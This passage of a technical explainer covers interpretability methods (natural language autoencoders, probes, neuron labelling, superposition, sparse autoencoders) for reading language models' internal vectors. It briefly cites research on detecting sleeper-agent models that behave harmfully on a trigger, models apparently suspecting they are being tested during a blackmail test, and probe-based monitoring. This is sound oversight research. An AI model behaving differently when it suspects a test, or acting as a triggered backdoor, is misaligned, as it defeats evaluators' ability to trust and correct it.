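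So the NLA helped, but at least 85% of these audits still failed. The NLA also had an advantage, because its verbalizer started as a copy of the target and so had already learned about the invented study. Some descriptions may reflect what the verbalizer knew rather than what the vector contained. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though they checked the grader against 22 reports they graded by hand.

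The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer just before the midpoint of the target model mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual preferences but never reward models. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it usually found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

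### Good reconstruction, false description

Suppose a verbalizer writes "Rome" for every vector about Paris and "Paris" for every vector about Rome. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, it can reproduce every vector perfectly from a false description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a vector while being wrong about what the vector does.

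Such a systematic exchange would be a private code between the two copies. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial texts, where the true content of every vector was known. The evidence from NLAs for real language models is more reassuring. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse, whereas a private code that depended on exact wording would have stopped working.

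False details are a more common problem. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in the descriptions from an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. If the reconstructor relied on a claim, changing it should have made the reconstruction worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 changes did so, although the reconstruction score was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test misses many real dependencies, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28% of the time. But even if the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be below 10%. Probes also recovered specific facts from these vectors about a third as accurately as the general topic, so many of the details were probably never in the vectors.

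*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an NLA's description of a vector can be told apart from a false one. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the test chose the candidate whose vector was closest to the real one. It chose the NLA's own description over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description with one false claim, it chose the NLA's description only 60.2% of the time. This second result is compatible with guessing, since it comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points. The test also assumed that the NLA's own description was true, which may have lowered the score. Still, the results suggest that the reconstructor can match a description to the right vector without separating true details from false ones.

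Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description's claims about a text's overall theme were true more often than its claims about names or quotations, and that claims recurring at several positions were more likely to be true. They also checked descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These became less common or stayed equally common when the researchers made test questions more realistic, and became more common when they pushed the model's vectors towards "this is a test". The descriptions therefore reflect something real in the model, but their frequency doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. The researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, and on a blackmail test this method missed suspicions that the model had stated openly.

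### Probes and their controls

Each probe tests for a single chosen property, so probes are narrower than lenses. The simplest probes are linear and predict $\hat{y} = g(Wx + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. The main risk is that the probe itself learns the task from those examples.

A control task estimates how much of a probe's success comes from this. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again. For a test of grammatical categories, for example, each word could receive a random category that it keeps in every sentence. The random categories have nothing to do with language, so the probe can only memorize them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

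$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose a large probe scores 92% on the real categories and 85% on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 88% and 55%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is 7 points, compared with 33 for the linear probe. The linear probe therefore gives better evidence that the vectors encode grammatical categories. The shuffled word properties in the BERT experiments on the embedding table served a similar purpose to the random categories.

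Complex probes can also compute a property that the vector doesn't directly represent. A large enough probe could work out from a number's digits whether it is prime, even if the language model never did. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with probes trained on random vectors. But a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, since the probe may be too simple to find it.

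Even high selectivity shows only that a property can be read from a vector, as the deletion experiments on BERT made clear. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers can run it on a text without the property and replace only the part of a vector that lies along the probe's direction with the same part from a text that has it. If the output changes as expected, the model uses information in that direction, at least in the texts tested.

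A probe used only for detection can be useful without such a test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared. The probe's direction was the average vector for prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous, minus the average for prompts in which it answers "no". The probe separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. The two groups were so far apart that many other directions might have separated them too, so the result doesn't show that the model represents danger along that direction.

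Probes can also stop working when the model changes. Dingeto found that their accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, and a simple linear correction restored the probes. Anyone who monitors a model with probes has to recheck them after every update.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Best use | What it requires | Warning signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
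| Logit lens | A first look at late layers | The model's weights | Early readings are unrelated tokens |
| Tuned lens | Finding where the output becomes predictable | Training a correction for each layer | The answer appears before intermediate steps that other lenses detect |
| Jacobian lens | Finding unspoken concepts to test | Gradients over about 1,000 texts | The reading is a word fragment, or swapping the concept changes nothing |
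| Patchscopes | A quick description without training | A suitable prompt | The answer is garbled or changes with the prompt |
| LatentQA | A specific question about a vector | Training on vectors with questions and answers | Rewording the question changes the answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | Suggesting explanations when the right question is unknown | Training two copies of the model | A detail contradicts the text or appears at only one position |
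| Probe | Detecting one known property in many texts | Labelled examples | Accuracy is nearly as high with random labels |

The logit lens is usually the best place to start because it needs no training. If its readings make no sense in the middle layers, the J-lens is a better next step than the tuned lens for studying intermediate reasoning. For large-scale monitoring, a linear probe is much more practical than an NLA, which writes about 500 tokens for every vector. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning alone took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

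A useful check on methods that answer in sentences is to give another language model only the original text and ask it the same question. If its answer is just as good, reading the vectors added little. Denamganaï argues that reading vectors can outperform reading the text only on claims that the text doesn't settle, such as what the model intends. These claims are also the hardest to verify, so they need the most support from interventions.

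None of these readings shows which layer added the information to the vector. Finding out requires examining what individual layers add, including what the neurons in the feed-forward layers add.

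## Explaining the feed-forward layer neuron by neuron

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so researchers can study each neuron separately to find out what activates it and what it adds to the residual stream. The large number of neurons makes this difficult. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Another difficulty is that many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, though researchers disagree about how often they actually do.

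### What a neuron reads and what it adds

In 2021, Geva, Schuster and colleagues described feed-forward layers as "key-value memories". A neuron's input vector is the key and its output vector is the value. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this view as one in which neurons detect textual patterns and promote particular tokens.

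The effect on tokens can be calculated from the weights. If neuron $u$ has activation $a_u$ and normalization is held fixed, the neuron directly changes the score of token $t$ by

$$\Delta_t = a_u\,(w^{\text{out}}_u \cdot u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding row. Suppose the activation is 2, the output vector is (0.5, −1), and three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The neuron raises the first token's score by 1 and lowers the others by 2 and 3. It would be a mistake to label this neuron only by the token it promotes, because its largest effect is to suppress the third.

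This calculation leaves out what later blocks do with the neuron's output, so it is most reliable near the end of the model. Shilov and colleagues found that neurons that promote or suppress single tokens are concentrated there. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks, two neurons in Layer 29 (counting from zero) lower the probability of "fraction". Neurons that help complete split words are most common in Layer 0, and those involved in arithmetic or retrieving information are most common around Layers 17 to 22. A language model assigned these categories, and the researchers warn that some may be wrong.

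Llama and Qwen models use a gated feed-forward layer, in which a neuron's activation is a product of two terms:

$$a_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u)\,(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$$

The second term can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Such a neuron can have positive activations on one kind of text and negative activations on another, so it may need two labels.

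### Labelling neurons automatically

Since nobody can read the texts for hundreds of thousands of neurons, researchers have language models write the labels. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and collect passages where it is high.
2. Show these passages to a second language model and ask it for a short description of what activates the neuron.
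3. Give a language model only the description and some new text, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The comparison is typically a correlation. If $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ is the predicted one, and bars denote averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

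Suppose the description is "words related to the military" and the new text is "The army crossed the river at dawn":

| | The | army | crossed | the | river | at | dawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 0.93. If we add the text "She whisked the egg whites", where the neuron's activation is 9 at "whisked" but the prediction is 0 throughout, the score for both texts together drops to 0.60. Someone who tested only passages about war would have missed this activation. The score therefore depends heavily on which texts the tester chooses, and these should include some chosen at random.

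In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives military words as an example of the labels. Only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%, had a label that scored above the project's threshold. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 wrote a poor label, or that the predicting model applied a good label badly. The share of neurons with a simple meaning could therefore have been much higher than 1.7%. Many people nevertheless took the figure as evidence that language models mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

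Other labelling methods also had problems, especially with later layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes one that condenses the passages that activate a neuron into a graph of token sequences. The graphs predicted activations well in early layers but less well in later ones, and the method worked only on models with an uncommon activation function called SoLU.

A good score doesn't show what the neuron does, either, because the procedure only observes activations. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, which found that some machine-written labels were wrong about when the neuron is active and some were wrong about its causal role.

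*NeuronScope* (2026) gives a neuron several labels instead of one. It breaks a description into simple conditions that researchers can test separately, then groups similar conditions into clusters. One neuron might have a cluster for causation and another for uses of prepositions. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a basic version of the method produced about five clusters per neuron. But a method that looks for several meanings will tend to find them, and the number of clusters doesn't show whether the meanings are related.

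### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats some typical examples of polysemantic neurons from ResNet50, a network that classifies images. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials, but the birds have no obvious connection to them.

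Superposition offers an explanation that doesn't require the items to have anything in common. A small example has three features and only two dimensions. Give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions. A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the vector and that feature's direction.

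| Features present | Vector | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A function that sets negative numbers to zero corrects the first row completely. In the second row, the two features that are present remain, but at half strength. In the third, all the information is gone. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently present in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one, but that share rises to 57% if each is present in half of all texts.

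Now suppose the two dimensions are two neurons in a gated layer. The first neuron has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for features 2 and 3. The second has an activation of 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. Both neurons are polysemantic, although each feature has a distinct direction.

If superposition is the main cause of polysemanticity, features that share a neuron should often be unrelated and should rarely occur together. Common features should also overlap less than rare ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports this last pattern in toy models, where the most common and important features get their own neurons. To look for superposition in real language models, the paper trained probes that could each use only a few neurons. It found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition, so the dispute is about which is more typical.

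A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer doesn't recognize what the inputs that activate it have in common. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks a system's entropy. The researcher might well see only a strange mixture of situations.

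### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Nick Cammarata started OpenAI's work on automatic labelling and now works at Goodfire. In October 2026 he argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers, himself included, had misread the main evidence for superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model Google built in 2014. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, because it responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks cat faces and the fronts of cars share a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to the Hindustan Times,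 it doesn't respond to the face of a dobermann.

The new label covers these extra cases as well as the old list. Someone who believed that the neuron detected cats and cars would have had no reason to expect it to respond to pool tables. But the V shape doesn't make the old label false. Head Topics says that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

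Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron first responds to one pattern, then to a related pattern, then to something related to that one. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses that looked like random characters. When he decoded them, he found that they contained "pr" words.

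Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, while under recursive generalization they share it because they are similar. If Cammarata is right, a patient explainer can find one label for the neuron, or a main label with a few related branches. If superposition is the main cause, the explainer should look for directions that combine several neurons rather than for a shared meaning.

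However, it is easy to find similarities after the fact. Each step in the chain cat, fur, coat, paint, car makes sense, but the chain doesn't give "cat" and "car" a common meaning. A useful control would be to mix the texts that activate two randomly chosen neurons and count how often the same auditor still finds one main job. A high rate of single meanings for individual neurons is good evidence only if the rate for these mixtures is much lower.

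### What the percentages count

Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, they estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
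| Unit counted | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Basis | All 307,200 neurons | Random sample of 500 | Preliminary audit |
| Criterion | The label predicts activations well enough to pass a threshold | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The main problem with comparing these percentages is that the criteria differ. The label for the military-words neuron scored only 0.60 because of one strong activation at "whisked". A strict threshold could reject that label, while a human auditor might decide that the neuron has one main function and a minor secondary one. Changing the criterion can therefore greatly raise the share of "explained" neurons without making any neuron more predictable. Better labelling models probably account for part of the increase too, but the published percentages don't show how much. Sampling error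 is a much smaller problem. If the 500 neurons were drawn at random, the margin of error around 70% is about 4 percentage points. Mowshowitz considers the work solid but overstated in places, and he also says that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable.

The unit also changed to the "pole", which most likely means one of the two signs of a neuron's activation, so that positive and negative activations count separately. This is a sensible way to label gated neurons, but it makes a high percentage easier to reach. In the example with features at 120 degrees, neither neuron has a single meaning, yet three of the four poles respond to only one feature. The fourth, the negative side of the first neuron, responds to two. By this count, a textbook case of superposition is 75% clean, so a high share of clean poles can't rule out superposition.

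Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also objects to the criterion. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a neuron, even if some of what it does makes sense. Weak activations make this difficult. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 at 1% of tokens and 0.5 at all the others. Someone who labels the neuron by its strong activations ignores the weak ones, which make up 83% of its total activation. The weak ones may be noise that cancels out across neurons, or they may carry information that the label leaves out.

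Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary. He also calls it highly speculative that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper, probably *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, which Goodfire published in November 2026. According to Shilov and colleagues, most of whom also work at Goodfire, that paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gives short descriptions that predict neurons' strong activations. This would partly answer the objection about loose labels, because prediction is a stricter test than an auditor's judgement, but it would leave the question of weak activations open.

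*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features learned by transcoders closely follow single neurons. Both results suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early, though neither shows that neurons have simple meanings.

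### What neurons do together

Nanda also worries that a neuron with a harmless label could have a different role in combination with others. The Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Labels for individual neurons can't rule this out, so researchers also have to test groups of neurons.

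Shilov and colleagues searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated which neurons mattered most to the next-token prediction in 10 million texts, then grouped neurons that mattered in the same texts unusually often. On new texts, they deleted a group to see whether the prediction changed. They then kept the group and deleted nearly all the other neurons in the same layers to see whether the model still made the same prediction.

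To measure the change, they used the KL divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without the group it predicts "crucial". Across texts ending in "an", deleting the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99, where 0 means that nothing changed. The researchers instead kept these six, along with four neurons that are important in a large share of all texts, and deleted the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median was then 0.053.

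| Function of the group | Neurons | Example | Prediction | Prediction without the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Copy a name from earlier text | 7 | A warning about malware disguised as "Delta.exe" | Delta | location |
| Multiply and divide | 42 | "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
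| Add | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |

The group for "an" also shows that testing one neuron at a time can be misleading. On 100 texts, with the other neurons in the six layers already deleted, the researchers tried every combination of the group's six neurons. Keeping only the Layer 14 neuron reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But deleting any one of the six while keeping the other five made almost no difference, so someone who deleted only the Layer 14 neuron would have concluded that the model doesn't use it. Other groups are less redundant. Deleting a single neuron from the copying group raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

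If deleting a neuron has no effect, an explainer should also delete other neurons that are active in the same texts before rejecting the neuron's label. If there is an effect, the explainer still has to compare it with the effect of deleting randomly chosen neurons. Deleting six random neurons instead of the "an" group left most predictions nearly unchanged.

Across all the new texts, groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, compared with 3% for random groups. Only 3.3% of texts had a group that did this for 12 or more layers. The attention heads and all the other layers worked normally in these tests, so even a successful group explains only part of a prediction. The search also examined only the last token position in each text, so it missed any group whose neurons work at different positions.

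A neuron can have a clear meaning and still be one of thousands that contribute to a prediction, so this result is compatible with Cammarata's 90%. But it limits how useful the labels are. For about nine texts in ten, the search found no small group of neurons that accounted for even one layer, and a complete explanation might need a very long list. The method's limits may explain part of this. The important features in those texts may also be spread over many neurons, and researchers have to learn new units from the model's activations to find such features.

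## Replacing neurons with learned sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns new units to use in place of neurons. Researchers call these units features, whether or not anyone can describe what they stand for. The SAE describes each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long list called the dictionary. Barez and colleagues trace this idea partly to work from the 1990s, in which researchers broke natural images down into basic patterns and found that these resembled the patterns that cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to.

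### Rebuilding a vector from a few features

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder computes an activation for every feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is a vector from the model, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list of activations $z$ usually has several times as many entries as $x$, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes the following loss over a very large number of vectors:

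$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes most activations to zero, with strength set by $\lambda$. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no gradient to train on. Training usually also keeps every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all activations and double all columns, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

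As an example, take a dictionary of four features in three dimensions, with no decoder bias:

$$f_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad f_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8), \quad f_3 = (0, 0.8, -0.6), \quad f_4 = (-0.6, 0, 0.8)$$

The vector $x = (2, 2, 1)$ has dot products of 2, 2, 1 and −0.4 with these directions. The table shows three ways to rebuild $x$.

| Rule | Activations | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
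| Keep the two largest | 2, 2, 0, 0 | (2, 1.2, 1.6) | 1 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 2$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 |
| Keep the three largest | 2, 2, 1, 0 | (2, 2, 1) | 0 |

With two active features at full strength, an error of (0, 0.8, −0.6) remains. Its squared length is 1, compared with 9 for $x$, so the two features account for 89% of the vector's squared length. A third feature would remove the error but make the description longer.

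For $\lambda = 2$, the second row has the lowest total loss, 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. The first row has a smaller error, but its total is 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. The penalty removes the third feature, but it also halves the first two, which are clearly present. This side effect is called shrinkage. Top-k SAEs avoid it by keeping the $k$ largest activations unchanged, as in the first row. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and leave activations above it unchanged.

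### Imitating a feed-forward layer

A transcoder has the same two steps, but it receives the input of a feed-forward layer and has to produce that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{FFN}(x) - (W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}})\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

with $z$ computed from $x$ as before. The only difference from the SAE loss is that $\mathrm{FFN}(x)$ replaces $x$ as the target. An SAE therefore describes what a vector contains at one place in the model, and a transcoder approximates the calculation that turns one vector into another.

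An explainer might find that a feature for Polish surnames before a layer activates some SAE feature after it, but this is shown only for the text tested. English surnames might activate the same feature in another text, and the SAE can't settle the question because it doesn't describe the layer in between. Each transcoder feature has its own input vector, so an explainer can read part of the answer from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied every row of GPT-2 small's embedding table by the input vector of one feature in the first block. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are surname endings, mainly Polish. This measures only the direct effect of the embeddings, so it is less informative about later blocks, where most of the vector entering the block comes from other layers.

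The same researchers examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in about as many of each kind, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. But 16 of those 38 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found a larger difference on four models. Their SAEs rebuilt the output of the feed-forward layer, while those in the blind test rebuilt its input. They also added a matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ to their transcoders that passes the input straight to the output, so the features don't have to reproduce the linear part of the layer's work. In their detection test, a language model read a feature's description and judged which of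 100 passages activated the feature. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. They also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the replacement took the layer's place.

| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Added loss, SAE | Added loss, skip transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
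| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

An ordinary transcoder for Pythia-160M scored 78.7% on detection but added 1.23% to the loss, more than the SAE did. So the lower loss comes from the extra matrix, and no feature describes what that matrix does. Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work. A transcoder may also compute the right output differently from the layer's own neurons, since training compares only the outputs.

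### What the training choices change

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how many features to include in its dictionary. For the middle layers, Barez and colleagues report dictionaries with about four to eight times as many features as the model's vectors have dimensions. Larger dictionaries can include rarer features that don't fit in a small one, which holds mostly common features, and they reconstruct the vectors with less error. The largest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had 16 million features, and the researchers lacked the computing power to train it as fully as the smaller ones.

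When Paulo and colleagues let an SAE on Pythia-160M use 64 features per token instead of 32, it became more accurate, but its features became harder to describe. The added loss fell from 1.10% to 0.79%, and the detection score fell from 70.2% to 67.2%. Skip transcoders largely avoided this trade-off, as their added loss fell from 0.73% to 0.59% while their detection score stayed at about 81%.

An SAE can read the residual stream or the output of a single layer. Paulo and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs at neighbouring points of the residual stream learn very similar features, presumably because each block passes most of the stream on unchanged. SAEs on the outputs of neighbouring feed-forward layers learn different features, so they cover a whole model with less repetition. Features in the first and last layers tend to respond to particular tokens.

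An SAE can't learn a feature for something that never occurs in its training text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE for GPT-4o that was trained first on ordinary pretraining text and then on conversations from the chat version. If an SAE trained only on web pages has no feature for polite refusals, that is poor evidence that the chat model doesn't represent them.

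### Splitting and absorption

An SAE with a larger dictionary can split one feature into several. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a small SAE has one feature for "bank" in any sense, and a larger SAE has separate features for investment banks and river banks. This kind of splitting is helpful, but the larger SAE may instead learn several narrow features that each respond to particular words, leaving no feature for the general concept. A count such as "the model has 12 features for finance" therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

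Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the word "short", so the model's vector at "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with these two features rebuilds the vector exactly, with a total activation of 2. An SAE whose "short" feature points along (0.71, 0.71) also rebuilds it, with one feature at 1.41. The second SAE has the lower penalty, so training favours it. Its "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S.

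The feature still looks correct in a list of the texts that activate it most, because all of them contain words with S. The list leaves out the words with S that fail to activate the feature. To find them, an explainer can train a linear probe for the same property and look for words where the probe responds and the feature doesn't. On those words, another active feature that points partly in the probe's direction has probably absorbed the property. Transcoders don't solve this problem. Paulo and colleagues measured about as much absorption in them as in SAEs, though their results were noisy.

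### Dead features and different random seeds

Some features never activate, and these dead features can make up 10% to 50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE, according to Barez and colleagues. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a feature as dead if it does not activate for 10 million tokens. It reports that almost all dead features were removed by adding a training term that makes them reconstruct part of the error left by the active features. Barez and colleagues mention another threshold, an activation rate below 0.01%. A feature just below that rate could activate nearly 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, so published counts of dead features are comparable only if they use the same definition.

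Two SAEs with the same design and training text can also learn different dictionaries if training starts from different random numbers. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same from one run to the next. Common features with a clear meaning are usually stable, while rare ones vary a lot. The "short" example shows how this can happen, because both dictionaries rebuilt the vector perfectly. A unique answer exists only under certain conditions. One is that the features' true directions barely overlap, which probably isn't true of language models.

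For this reason, a feature from a single run is one possible description of the model. Anyone who bases a claim on a rare feature should check whether it appears in a second run. Similarly, if two runs of one type of SAE differ by more than two types differ from each other, comparing the types doesn't show which is better.

### Overlap, circles and leftover error

Features with similar directions may be duplicates, but a high cosine isn't enough to show that they interfere with each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, multiply three quantities to measure how much two features interact:

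$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the dot product of the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often the features are active together, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations when both are active. Two features with a dot product of 0.4 that are active together on 0.1% of tokens, with an average product of 20, have an interaction of 0.008. Two features with a dot product of 0.1 that are active together on 20% of tokens, with an average product of 5, have an interaction of 0.1, more than ten times as large. In SAEs on Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found that stricter designs reduced overlap mainly between features that were active together.

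Overlap between feature directions can also carry meaning. Costa and Tolooshams cite work by Engels and colleagues on cyclic structures, such as the days of the week and the months of the year. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle, and an SAE learns one feature for each day. Each feature would have an obvious label, but the labels would leave out the order of the days, which is in the angles between the directions. Neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.62, and days three apart would have a cosine of −0.90. If the model works out "three days after Monday" by rotating around the circle, no single feature describes the calculation. When several features have labels from one ordered set, plotting their directions together can show whether they form such a structure.

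Whatever the features leave out remains as error. An SAE on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B raised the prediction loss by 1.5%. If the original loss were 3, this would lower the probability of the correct token by about 4% on average. These errors add up when an explanation covers many layers. The error may also contain features that the dictionary lacks, so an explanation based only on active features should include how much of the vector they account for.

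### Supposed reasoning features

Many researchers have looked for features that respond when a model reasons. They typically compare activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text and pick the features with the largest difference. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that this procedure tends to find features that respond to words that accompany reasoning, such as "wait".

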